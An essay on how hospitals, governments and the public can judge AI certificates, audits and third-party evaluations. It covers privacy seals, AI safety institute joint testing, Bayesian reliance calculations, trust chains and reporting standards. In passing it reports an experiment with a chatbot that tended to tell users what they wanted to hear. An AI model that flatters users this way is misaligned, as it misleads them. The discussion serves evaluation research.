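A patient whose records pass through the summarising software will never read the laboratory's report, and may not know that the hospital uses AI at all. At most, she will probably see a badge on a leaflet or a sentence saying the product is certified. Officials abroad have more time and expertise, but they too may receive only another government's result and have no practical way to repeat the test.

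Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that documents about an AI system can't give someone like the patient a reason to trust it. In much of the research they criticise, the user judges how capable and well-meaning a system is, decides to take a risk on it, and then acts. The patient lacks the expertise to judge the software, can't tell what the risks are, and never had the chance to refuse it. She also encounters too many systems to form a view of each. Knowles and Richards therefore think the public trusts or distrusts AI as an institution, meaning the rules organisations have to follow and the resources for enforcing them.

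Knowles and Richards give the example of a white coat, by which a patient recognises a doctor. Such a signal keeps its meaning only while somebody visibly punishes those who break the rules behind it. For AI, they want technically competent auditors with the power to act, an agreed language for ideas such as fairness, and public acknowledgement when someone detects and withdraws a harmful system. Developers would still document their systems in detail, but for auditors rather than the public. Knowles and Richards suspect that explaining a system's inner workings to the public erodes trust, because it implies that people have to check for themselves.

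This account of where public trust comes from is plausible, but it rests on sociological theory, and people can trust a visible authority that doesn't deserve it. Knowles and Richards accept that certification helps only if it represents a genuine audit. The patient can't tell whether it does, just as Zholia Alemi's patients couldn't tell that she had no medical qualification.

### What a certificate covers

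Before issuing a certificate, a certification body (or certifier) audits a company against the requirements in a standard. The company usually pays for the audit. An accreditor, often a national organisation, checks that the certifier has competent staff, sound procedures and no conflicts of interest. The accreditor typically examines the certifier's files and watches some of its auditors at work, but doesn't repeat their audits. A hospital that relies on a certificate therefore relies on the certifier to have audited the company properly, and on the accreditor to notice if the certifier's audits are often inadequate.

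Without accreditation, a certificate may mean very little, because almost anyone can set up as a certifier. But accreditation doesn't guarantee honest work, as the certified pollution auditors in Gujarat showed.

The best-known management-system standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. A certificate confirms that the organisation has such a system and follows it, within a stated scope. It doesn't confirm that any model is accurate or safe, and the standard sets no maximum error rate.

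A company could therefore hold a valid certificate while its software omitted 30 allergies in 4,000 summaries. The auditor would object if the company had never considered the risk or had ignored complaints about it, but might find nothing wrong if the company had recorded the risk, judged it acceptable and assigned someone to monitor it. The hospital can still infer from the certificate that a report of a missing allergy will probably reach someone responsible for dealing with it. That may stay true for longer than a test result, because companies tend to change their procedures less often than their models. The hospital still needs the laboratory's test to learn the omission rate. It should also check the certificate's scope, which may cover a different product or office.

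*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared ten standards, laws, benchmarks and labels for AI. It rated ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on independent assurance and on covering a system's whole life, but gave it the lowest mark on real-world impact and on giving buyers a usable signal. The low mark for signalling seems fair, because companies advertise the certificate and a buyer who takes it as a verdict on the product has misunderstood it.

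### Certified websites that were less trustworthy

Website privacy seals are a warning about certificates that are easy to get. In the late 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed these seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. The best-known certifier, TRUSTe, charged websites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on the websites' own descriptions of their practices.

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with a seal were more trustworthy than sites without one. A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to get it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman suspected adverse selection, in which untrustworthy sites are more likely to get the seal because they have more to gain from looking respectable.

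To find out how sites really behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each web form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware. Edelman applied the results to about half a million of the most popular sites.

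| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy share of sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A visitor who saw the TRUSTe seal should therefore have become slightly more suspicious, although about 19 in 20 sites with the seal were fine. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

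BBBOnLine checked applicants more thoroughly and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. The sites it certified were more often trustworthy than other sites, but the difference isn't statistically significant. If they had been no better than other sites, about 7 would have been expected to be untrustworthy, and there would still have been about a 7% chance of finding 3 or fewer. Careful checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

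Edelman also checked TRUSTe's old membership lists and found that none of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. The trend is uncertain because he had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour. It fits his explanation that a weak seal can survive because respectable early members give it a good reputation and users are slow to notice when worse ones join. TRUSTe had little reason to turn worse sites away, since it earned a fee only from sites it certified. By one count, it had revoked two certificates in ten years.

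TRUSTe (2006) had already rejected the findings when an earlier version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also complained that SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board Edelman had disclosed he sat, sometimes rated sites too harshly. Edelman had named four bad examples. TRUSTe said two had left the programme and a third had never been a member but was on its public list by mistake. This answers part of the criticism of TRUSTe's standards, but anyone who had looked up the third company would have found it listed as certified.

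Some of the disagreement was about what the seal meant. TRUSTe's privacy rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or forbid it to offer spyware, so a site could follow every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman thinks users took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. Millions of visitors saw the seal, but TRUSTe's terms and conditions prohibited users from relying on its certifications at all, which on the assurance view means that TRUSTe withdrew the assurance it had displayed.

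The FTC (2015) alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews between 2006 and 2013 and misrepresented its status as a non-profit. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014), the company agreed to pay $200,000. Its chief executive regretted the failures but called them isolated, and said the company had done most of the reviews.

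For Knowles and Richards, a penalty like this is part of what makes an institution trustworthy, because it shows that someone enforces the rules. But this penalty came years after the first missed reviews, and the FTC had encouraged people to trust seals, so visible authorities helped create unjustified trust as well as correct it. It is not yet known whether AI certificates attract worse companies, but this is more likely if certifiers depend on applicants' own descriptions and rarely refuse or revoke a certificate.

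### How people respond to labels on AI

Edelman studied whether labels deserve trust, while several experiments on AI have tested whether people trust them. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census. Labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally made no difference, but people who trusted the issuing institution also trusted the AI system more. The two findings are compatible if participants in the first study assumed that a respectable body had issued the label.

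The exception in the second study supports Knowles and Richards, since it suggests that a seal's effect comes from the authority behind it. Wischnewski and colleagues also found that participants wanted verification most, even though they understood seals for verified systems least. This too is to be expected if people want someone competent to do the checking for them, but it means they may misjudge what has been checked.

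The wording of a label can also mislead. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then described three situations involving AI in cars. The choice of word didn't significantly change how people judged the situations, but those who read "trustworthy" saw the technology as easier to use and more benevolent. A certifier that doesn't want people to think software has goodwill would do better to call it "reliable".

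People may also change their opinion of a system without changing how they use it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that tended to tell them what they wanted to hear. Some saw a warning about this tendency or its effects, and others saw no label. The warnings lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their trust in its performance by 0.11. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that mattered. The warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. Certificates might work differently from warnings, but a survey that measures only trust could easily overstate the effect of either.

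A certificate may do most harm if it makes people less careful. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI, describes an academic study in which 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first made them more trusting and less vigilant, but these effects shrank once they had used the system. If that summary is accurate, seeing a system's mistakes can correct the trust created by a misleading certificate. A doctor who reads a summary with a missing allergy sees nothing wrong, so experience may not correct her trust for a long time. The hospital should keep its pharmacist's checks however many certificates the company has.

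### A proposal to certify results

Papakonstantinou and colleagues published their comparison in July 2026 to support a proposal for a new kind of certificate. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, which has real-world effects that outsiders can verify. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones discount every claim, so a company that spends heavily on safety can't recover the cost. None of the ten schemes in the comparison requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves.

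They want independent certifiers to assess systems in use, over their whole life, and to publish results that buyers can compare. A company would need to meet basic standards for governance and risk to get a certificate, and could earn a higher tier with better evidence of benefit. The tiers are modelled partly on LEED, which certifies buildings at four levels and gives separate credit for areas such as energy, water and materials. For the summarising software, a low tier might be based on pre-release tests and a higher one on evidence that hospitals using it made fewer prescribing errors.

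One objection is that companies can't yet measure all this. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which certifiers could standardise and verify. That seems a good answer for the lowest tier, but much of this material is the same pre-release testing and compliance paperwork that they consider inadequate evidence of trustworthiness. A company could hold the lowest-tier certificate for years without showing any benefit, and buyers might not notice the tier.

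Others may object that this is a job for the law, which has democratic authority and can compel companies to comply. Papakonstantinou and colleagues agree that law should set the minimum, but think it moves too slowly to do everything. They propose that standards translate legal duties into technical requirements and that certifiers check compliance. They cite Connecticut, whose governor signed a law in June 2026 setting up a pilot programme for independent verification organisations.

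They find it more worrying that buyers may not care, and may keep choosing on price, convenience or brand. They propose building the certificate into decisions that companies can't avoid, such as procurement rules and insurance pricing. This has worked for SOC 2, a voluntary standard for how service companies protect customer data, which became practically compulsory once large customers demanded it. This requirement would also give weak companies a stronger reason to seek the certificate, so the certifier would have to be much better than TRUSTe at refusing them. The proposal calls for certifiers with no conflict of interest, public-interest oversight and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results, but it doesn't settle who would pay the certifiers.

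### Accepting another country's test

Governments have long accepted each other's tests of ordinary products under mutual recognition agreements. The exporting country typically names laboratories it considers competent to test goods against the importing country's rules, and the importing country accepts their results. For example, under a 1998 agreement between the European Union and the United States, approved American laboratories can test telecommunications equipment against European rules. The importing country can still challenge a laboratory's competence, inspect goods on sale and remove any that fail.

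The importing country has good reasons to rely on a test it didn't run. It wrote the rules, including the pass mark, and it has ways to catch a bad laboratory or a bad product. Governments can't easily copy this arrangement for advanced AI, because they have few agreed pass marks for a laboratory to apply.

Instead, they have tested models together. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, a study from November 2026, examines the three joint exercises published by the international network of AI safety institutes, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The researchers recorded what each of ten member institutes did in each exercise, producing 29 records. They asked who designed the tests and who ran the models.

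In the first exercise, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's Llama models. The second, in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and ten languages. Singapore led the language part, ran all the main tests on its own platform, and wrote the guide that other institutes used to judge the answers. Kenya's institute judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them.

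Kenya did more in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents. It created ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the tools the agents needed. Besides the leads, only one other institute contributed new tasks. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and set the scoring framework. France, Korea and Australia also contributed to the design, and each ran models. The reports on the three exercises don't mention Kenya running a model.

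They don't mention Canada running one either, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The researchers note that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members', and that Kenya and Canada may have chosen their roles. They also acknowledge that their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests, so institutes without that ability come out as less independent partly by definition.

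An institute's role still affects what its government can claim to know.

| What the institute did | What it knows first-hand | What it has to take from others |
|---|---|---|
| Led and ran the tests (Singapore, fraud tests) | Which model and settings it used, and what the model did | Translations and judgements in other members' languages |
| Ran tests that others designed (EU AI Office, cybersecurity) | What happened in its own runs | Much of the case that the tasks measure the right thing |
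| Wrote tasks and judged answers (Kenya) | Whether its tasks resemble fraud in Kenya, and whether the Kiswahili answers it saw were harmful | That the answers came from the stated model and settings, and that none were missing |

Kenya's government has fairly good reasons to believe the results. Singapore's institute didn't build the models and had no obvious motive to misreport the results, and Kenyan staff saw much of the material. But Kenya is still relying on Singapore's testimony. A Kenyan official could accurately say "our institute helped to design and check a test that Singapore ran", but "our institute tested the model" would claim too much.

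Kenya has better evidence than the leaders about the Kiswahili answers, because its own reviewers judged them. In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and in most risk categories they disagreed most for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya should therefore prefer its reviewers' judgements to the automated scores. India had no institute in the exercise, so an Indian official who wants to use the Telugu and Hindi results has less evidence.

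Kenya took a larger part in the work than a country in a mutual recognition agreement does, but it had less control. It didn't set the scoring rules, and the published records give it no right to rerun the tests or reuse the tools. The researchers recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the exercise and be free to publish separately. Even a small check would help. Anyone can download the two models from the February 2025 language tests, so Kenya could rent computing power, rerun a random sample of the Kiswahili prompts and compare the answers with those it received from Singapore. If only the developer can run a model, Kenya would need the developer to give it access.

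## Working out how far to rely, with numbers

After all these checks, the hospital still has to decide whether to use the summarising software. The published result is a pass, but the test might pass a bad system, the laboratory might not report what it found, and the company might be holding back other reports. Some arithmetic shows how much each doubt matters. The example below is invented, including its numbers.

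### One pass and two parties

Suppose the hospital and the company both want to know whether the software omits fewer than 1 in 1,000 recorded allergies. Before any test, both think there is a 60% chance that it does. The laboratory's test passes 90% of systems that meet this standard and 20% of those that don't. The software passes.

The company watched the test. Of 1,000 systems like this one, 600 would meet the standard, and 540 of those would pass. Of the 400 that would not meet it, 80 would also pass. So 540 of the 620 passes come from systems that meet the standard, and the company's probability that this system does rises from 0.6 to 0.87.

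The hospital sees only the published pass. It thinks the laboratory reports its result faithfully with probability 0.7, and otherwise reports a pass whatever the result. The company might also have ordered three such reports from different laboratories and published one that passed. In that case, we assume the reports are independent once we know whether the software meets the standard.

If the software had a 0.6 probability of meeting the standard before the evidence, the new probability that it does is 0.6g / (0.6g + 0.4b), where g is the chance of seeing the evidence when the software meets the standard and b is the chance when it doesn't.

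| What the party knows | g | b | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company saw the software pass | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| The hospital sees a published pass, and only one report exists | 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 = 0.93 | 0.7 × 0.20 + 0.3 = 0.44 | 0.76 |
| The hospital sees a published pass, and the company could order three | 1 − 0.07³ = 0.9997 | 1 − 0.56³ = 0.82 | 0.65 |

In the last row, a bad system has an 82% chance of getting at least one pass, so the hospital learns very little from a pass.

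A published pass should also make the hospital slightly more suspicious of the laboratory. With a single report, 734 of the 1,000 systems would get a published pass, and 300 of those would come from a laboratory that would have reported a pass regardless. The probability that the report is faithful therefore falls from 0.70 to 434/734, or 0.59.

### When to rely

Suppose that, for either party, the loss from relying on the software if it falls short is four times the gain from relying on it if it meets the standard. By the earlier rule for weighing the two losses, a party should rely on it only if the chance that it falls short is below 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, so the probability that it meets the standard has to be above 0.80. The company puts that probability at 0.87 and should rely on the software, while the hospital puts it at 0.76 and should not. They can disagree about the same test, with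 the same stakes, without either being careless or timid.

More often, people disagree because their stakes differ, as in the argument from inductive risk. If the hospital's loss from a mistake were only three times the gain, its threshold would be 0.75 and the published pass would be enough.

### Which disclosure would help most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

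| Change | Only one report exists | The company could order three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| The laboratory certainly reports faithfully | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| The test passes 10% of bad systems, not 20% | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| The test passes every good system, not 90% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| The starting probability is 0.70, not 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| The hospital runs an equally good test itself, and the software passes | 0.93 | 0.89 |

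If the hospital knows that only one report exists, the most useful thing the company or laboratory can disclose is evidence that the laboratory reported what it found, such as the full test log or a signed machine record. The hospital reaches the 0.80 threshold once it thinks there is an 82% chance that the laboratory is faithful. A better test helps less, because the hospital still suspects the laboratory may ignore the result. To reach the threshold through a better test alone, the share of bad systems that pass would have to fall from 20% to below 7%.

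If the company could have ordered three reports, nothing it discloses about the published one can raise the hospital's probability to 0.80. Proof that it ordered only one would raise the probability to 0.76. Publishing all three could change the probability much more, in either direction. Given that at least one report was a pass, there is a 56% chance that all three were, which would raise the probability to 0.93, a 26% chance that one was a failure, which would lower it to 0.46, and a 19% chance that two were, which would lower it to 0.05. A reported failure lowers the probability so much because, in this example, an unfaithful laboratory never reports one.

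The hospital's own test is more useful than any assurance about the published report, even when the company may be hiding failures. But it costs the hospital money, and a small trial may be less accurate than the laboratory's.

### Trust passed along a chain

The hospital may be further from the test than this, for example if it hears about the software from a purchasing group, which in turn trusts the laboratory. Subjective logic is a method for calculating how much to believe a claim that has passed through such a chain. *Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013) replaces a single probability with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that a claim is true (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u). This distinguishes a fair coin, which we know lands heads half the time, from a question on which we have no evidence.

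The numbers can come from counting observations. In *Exploring Different Types of Trust Propagation*, Jøsang, Marsh and Pope convert r good observations and s bad ones into a belief b = r/(r + s + 2), a disbelief d = s/(r + s + 2) and an uncertainty u = 2/(r + s + 2). Seven good observations and one bad one therefore give b = 0.7, d = 0.1 and u = 0.2. A fourth number, the base rate a, is the probability someone would assign without any evidence. The overall probability is b + au.

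Let A be the party that receives a recommendation, B the party that makes it, and x the claim. Jøsang's basic discounting rule multiplies B's belief and disbelief by A's belief in B, and turns the remainder into uncertainty:

b(A:B, x) = b(A, B) × b(B, x)

d(A:B, x) = b(A, B) × d(B, x)

u(A:B, x) = d(A, B) + u(A, B) + b(A, B) × u(B, x)

Suppose the laboratory's belief that the software meets the standard is 0.8, the purchasing group trusts the laboratory at 0.7, and the hospital trusts the purchasing group at 0.7. The hospital's belief is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.39.

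| Whose opinion | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability, with a base rate of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| The purchasing group's | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| The hospital's | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

The hospital's belief that the software is good enough has fallen to 0.39, but its disbelief has fallen too and its uncertainty has grown, so 0.39 is not a 39% chance that the software is good enough. With more links, the probability would move back towards the base rate of 0.60, which is what it would be if nobody had said anything.

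The rule doesn't quite match the earlier calculation. If the company's 0.87 reaches the hospital through one link trusted at 0.7, discounting gives 0.7 × 0.87 + 0.3 × 0.60, or 0.79, compared with 0.76 earlier. The results differ because discounting keeps trust in the laboratory at 0.7, while the earlier method lowers it to 0.59 after a pass. The earlier method is better when an evaluator is known to flatter.

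Another of Jøsang's rules assumes that a distrusted source says the opposite of what it believes, which makes sense only when that is plausible. A further rule trusts strangers according to how honest people are in the place they come from. In a town where 99% of people are honest, a visitor who knows nothing about the first person she meets would accept that person's firm recommendation with a belief of 0.99. Jøsang finds this intuitive in some cases but risky in long chains, and calls the basic rule "safe and conservative". *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (2013) discusses a deliberately naive rule under which a source's certain disbelief is accepted in full, however little anyone trusts the source.

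Experiments can't easily settle which rule is right. *Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) acknowledges that no benchmark exists for comparing such models and that the value of long chains of trust is debatable. The 0.39 therefore comes from a reasonable convention, and the hospital shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

### Whether trust is transitive at all

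Trust would be transitive if A trusted C whenever A trusted B and B trusted C. Christianson and Harbison (1997), in *Why isn't trust transitive?*, deny that it has to be. They worry that B could add to the things A trusts without A's consent, or even A's knowledge. If trust passed along automatically, nobody could control the risks they were taking.

*Living in an Impossible World* (Christianson, 2013) gives an everyday example. Bob has had excellent service from Carol's garage and honestly recommends it to Alice. But Carol treated Bob so well because she is attracted to him. Alice gets a worse deal, even though Bob was right to trust Carol and Alice was right to think Bob honest.

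Christianson also shows that one argument for trust being transitive fails because it assumes that a claim means the same thing to two different listeners. In the argument, Alice hears Carol make a claim. Alice reasons that Bob, who trusts Carol, would believe the claim if he had heard it, and that Bob is competent, so the claim must be true. This reasoning would work even if Bob were a liar, which suggests that it is flawed. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol holds a spare copy of Bob's secret key and asks Alice to tell him that his key is a certain string of characters. Bob knows this means that Carol has destroyed the key, but Alice takes the message literally. The hospital could misread a laboratory's phrase "no material findings" in the same way if the laboratory and the company had privately agreed what counts as material.

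Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, accepts much of this, and calls trust "only conditionally transitive". Alice may trust Bob to mind her child, and Bob may trust Eric to mend his car, but this gives Alice no reason to trust Eric with either. Every link in the chain must concern the same matter. The last link must be trust in someone's ability to do the job, which Jøsang calls functional trust, and all earlier links must be trust in someone's ability to recommend, which he calls referral trust. ITU's *Trust in ICT 2017* (2017) similarly treats referral trust as transitive within the same scope and functional trust as not transitive. Recommendations should rest on first-hand experience, and the same party should not appear twice in a chain. Jøsang also prefers recommendations to be passed on unaltered, so the hospital should ask for the laboratory's report even if the purchasing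 group has written a summary.

These conditions remove most of the disagreement, since a hospital that checks them has chosen its risks. They don't cover the case of Carol's garage, where Bob's recommendation was honest, first-hand and about the right subject. The hospital also needs a reason to think the laboratory would treat it the same way as whoever recommended the laboratory. In the Gujarat experiment, the same audit firms reported more honestly when the plants hadn't chosen or paid them. A regulator that had appointed one of those firms could have sincerely recommended it to a bank and still misled the bank, if the bank was reading a report the plant had paid for.

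Christianson points out that reliance, unlike trust, passes along automatically. If the laboratory relies on a subcontractor to read the Polish records, the hospital relies on that subcontractor too, even if it doesn't know the subcontractor exists. The discounting rule covers only the links the hospital knows about.

### Where the numbers would come from

The hospital can probably estimate its own stakes better than anyone else can. The starting probability of 0.60 is harder to estimate. Ideally it would be the share of similar products that have met the same standard, but few buyers have such a record, so it will usually be a guess. The guess matters a great deal, because starting at 0.66 would have let the single published pass raise the hospital's estimate to just over 0.80. The hospital should repeat the calculation with several starting values and be wary of any decision that depends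 on which one it uses.

An evaluator can estimate its method's false positive rate by testing the method on cases where it knows the right answer. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports such a check on 20 components with nothing to find. The method flagged none of them, which gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on its error rate for similar cases. A laboratory could run the same kind of check on software known to omit too many allergies. If it found an error rate of 13.9%, the hospital's probability after one published pass would rise only from 0.76 to 0.78.

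Sometimes the number of test questions alone shows that a pass is weak evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model giving harmful answers to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a test with 313 prompts. If bad systems passed the laboratory's test 73% of the time, even the company that watched the test would raise its confidence in the system only from 0.60 to 0.65.

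More prompts of the same kind may not help if a model misbehaves only in rare circumstances. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when those circumstances hardly ever occur in the test, safe and unsafe models produce nearly identical records, so no evaluator can reliably use the records to tell them apart. Chance also affects whether a system passes. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a run on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, in which a system answered 63% of the questions correctly, while an estimate that allowed for variation between runs centred on 54%. If the pass mark had been 60%, the system would have passed on that run even though the estimate centred below the mark.

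The 0.7 for faithful reporting is the weakest number, because estimating it requires someone to repeat the evaluator's work. The Gujarat data show how to make such an estimate. Under the old system, auditors reported 85% of readings within the limits, while the back-checks found 56%. If an unfaithful auditor always reports a pass, the share of faithful readings, r, satisfies 0.56r + (1 − r) = 0.85, so r is about 0.34. With 0.34 in place of 0.7, the hospital would move only to 0.67. Pollution auditors are not AI evaluators, but the calculation suggests that 0.7 could be generous for an evaluator whom the developer chose and paid.

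### Why several evaluations may count as one

Three favourable evaluations are worth less than they seem if they share a source of error, as in Goldman's warning about a guru's disciples. Jøsang, Marsh and Pope quantify this by adding independent observations together and averaging those that overlap completely. For two laboratories that each made seven good observations and one bad one, the combined belief is 0.78 if they tested different records, 0.75 if half of their observations overlap, and 0.70 if they tested the same records, which is no higher than for one laboratory alone.

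Researchers have measured correlated errors in panels of AI judges that grade test answers. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges.

| Panel | Number of judges | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) | 9 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 | 2.6 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) | 10 | 3.5 |

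All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Adding judges soon stops helping, because at the correlation of 0.36 found in *SynthAVE*, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than three independent judges. Choosing judges from different model families helps only partly, since errors in *SynthAVE* had a correlation of 0.34 between families and 0.53 within them. Any figure for the correlation between human evaluators at different organisations would be a guess.

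The hospital can still see what difference dependence could make. Suppose exactly three reports on the software exist, the company has published them all, and all three are passes.

| How the three reports are related | Hospital's probability |
|---|---|
| Independent tests by independent laboratories | 0.93 |
| Independent tests, but a shared funder determines whether all three laboratories report faithfully or none does | 0.799 |
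| All three repeat one set of results | 0.76 |

Only the independent reports raise the hospital's probability above 0.80. With the shared funder, a fourth pass would lower the probability to 0.79. Even a good system fails an honest test one time in ten, so a long run of passes starts to suggest that none of the laboratories would report a failure.

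## Writing a report for readers who did not commission it

The hospital had to guess most of the numbers in that calculation because the laboratory's report didn't contain them. The laboratory knew how the company had chosen it, what the contract let it publish and how often its test had passed faulty software. It may have left this out because its client already knew it or had never asked. An evaluator that expects strangers to use its report has to include such information, because those readers know only what the report contains.

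### What readers need to know

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, reviewed 25 earlier works, interviewed 10 experts and drew up a checklist of six features for reporting the circumstances of an evaluation. They then scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information.

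| Feature | What the evaluator should report | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Their expertise and background | 0.75 |
| What they evaluated | Version, scope, purpose, and what would make the findings obsolete | 1.25 |
| How they evaluated it | Method, and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | What they could see, with how much time, money and computing power | 0.35 |
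| Integrity | Who selected and paid them, and under what contract | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, and where to send corrections | 1.10 |

Only 7 of the 20 reports described the auditors' access or resources. Three covered selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, but mostly for the people who provided human scores for comparison. Four mentioned peer review or another quality check before publication. None gave conditions under which the findings would stop applying.

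Most of these reports came from developers describing their own models, which may explain some of the gaps. But seven came from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, and none of those scored any points for integrity. Practice has since improved in at least one case. METR described its contract with OpenAI when it reported on GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. The scores measure only how much a report discloses, so an evaluator that says nobody reviewed its work, and explains why, gets full marks for that item.

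The experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed thought that other evaluators use these reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers have little time and often read them only at a high level. That would help explain why the reports cover methods better than financial details.

The laboratory that tested the summarising software should begin with the claim it tested and the pass mark it set beforehand. It should identify the version and settings, and say whether it ran the software or only read the company's documents. The Frontier Model Forum points out that documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what the company operates. The laboratory could address conflicts of interest by writing "the company chose us from three bidders, paid us £40,000 in advance and buys no other services from us".

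The laboratory should also name whoever reviewed the report and say what they could see, because a statistician who had all the data is a better check than one who read only the draft. It should list what it didn't test, such as handwritten notes or children's records. The report needs more than an expiry date, because the company could change the software a week after the test. Staufer and colleagues suggest other triggers, such as substantial retraining, a new component or a new use. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. The laboratory would have to keep a public page showing whether each report is still valid so that readers could find out.

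### A stricter standard for one kind of test

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a more detailed standard for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts, including some from AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. All the information must be in one document, so that readers don't have to search another paper for the human scores.

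To meet one criterion, a report must state which scores would show that a model has or lacks the dangerous ability, and whether the evaluator decided this before the test. In a sample answer about laboratory troubleshooting by McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert ability, while a higher score would mean more tests are needed. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about it. Like the audit card, STREAM assesses only the reporting, so a full account of a badly designed test could meet every criterion.

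Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in part or in full. No report met any of the other seven, which include giving an example question and stating what evidence would prove the conclusions wrong. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and the reports predate it, but the companies could challenge the scores before publication. Each company met some criteria that the others missed, so all three could improve by copying each other.

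Some of the missing details would have changed a reader's conclusions. OpenAI gave o3 a virology test in which it had to pick one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model has to find every correct answer. In that format o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI mentioned the format in its report but didn't warn that an easier test might hide a difference between the models.

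Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers of its chart could see that the model had improved but not whether it had reached expert level. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although on one test the experts had faced a harder format.

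### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose the laboratory's report contains the sentence "Extensive testing shows that the software is safe for routine use." A version that the hospital could use might be:

> In May 2026, we ran version 3.2, with the settings supplied to hospitals, on 4,000 emergency records in English and Polish, chosen at random from two hospitals. It left out an allergy from 2 of the 1,000 summaries that should have mentioned one (0.2%; 95% confidence interval 0.02% to 0.72%).

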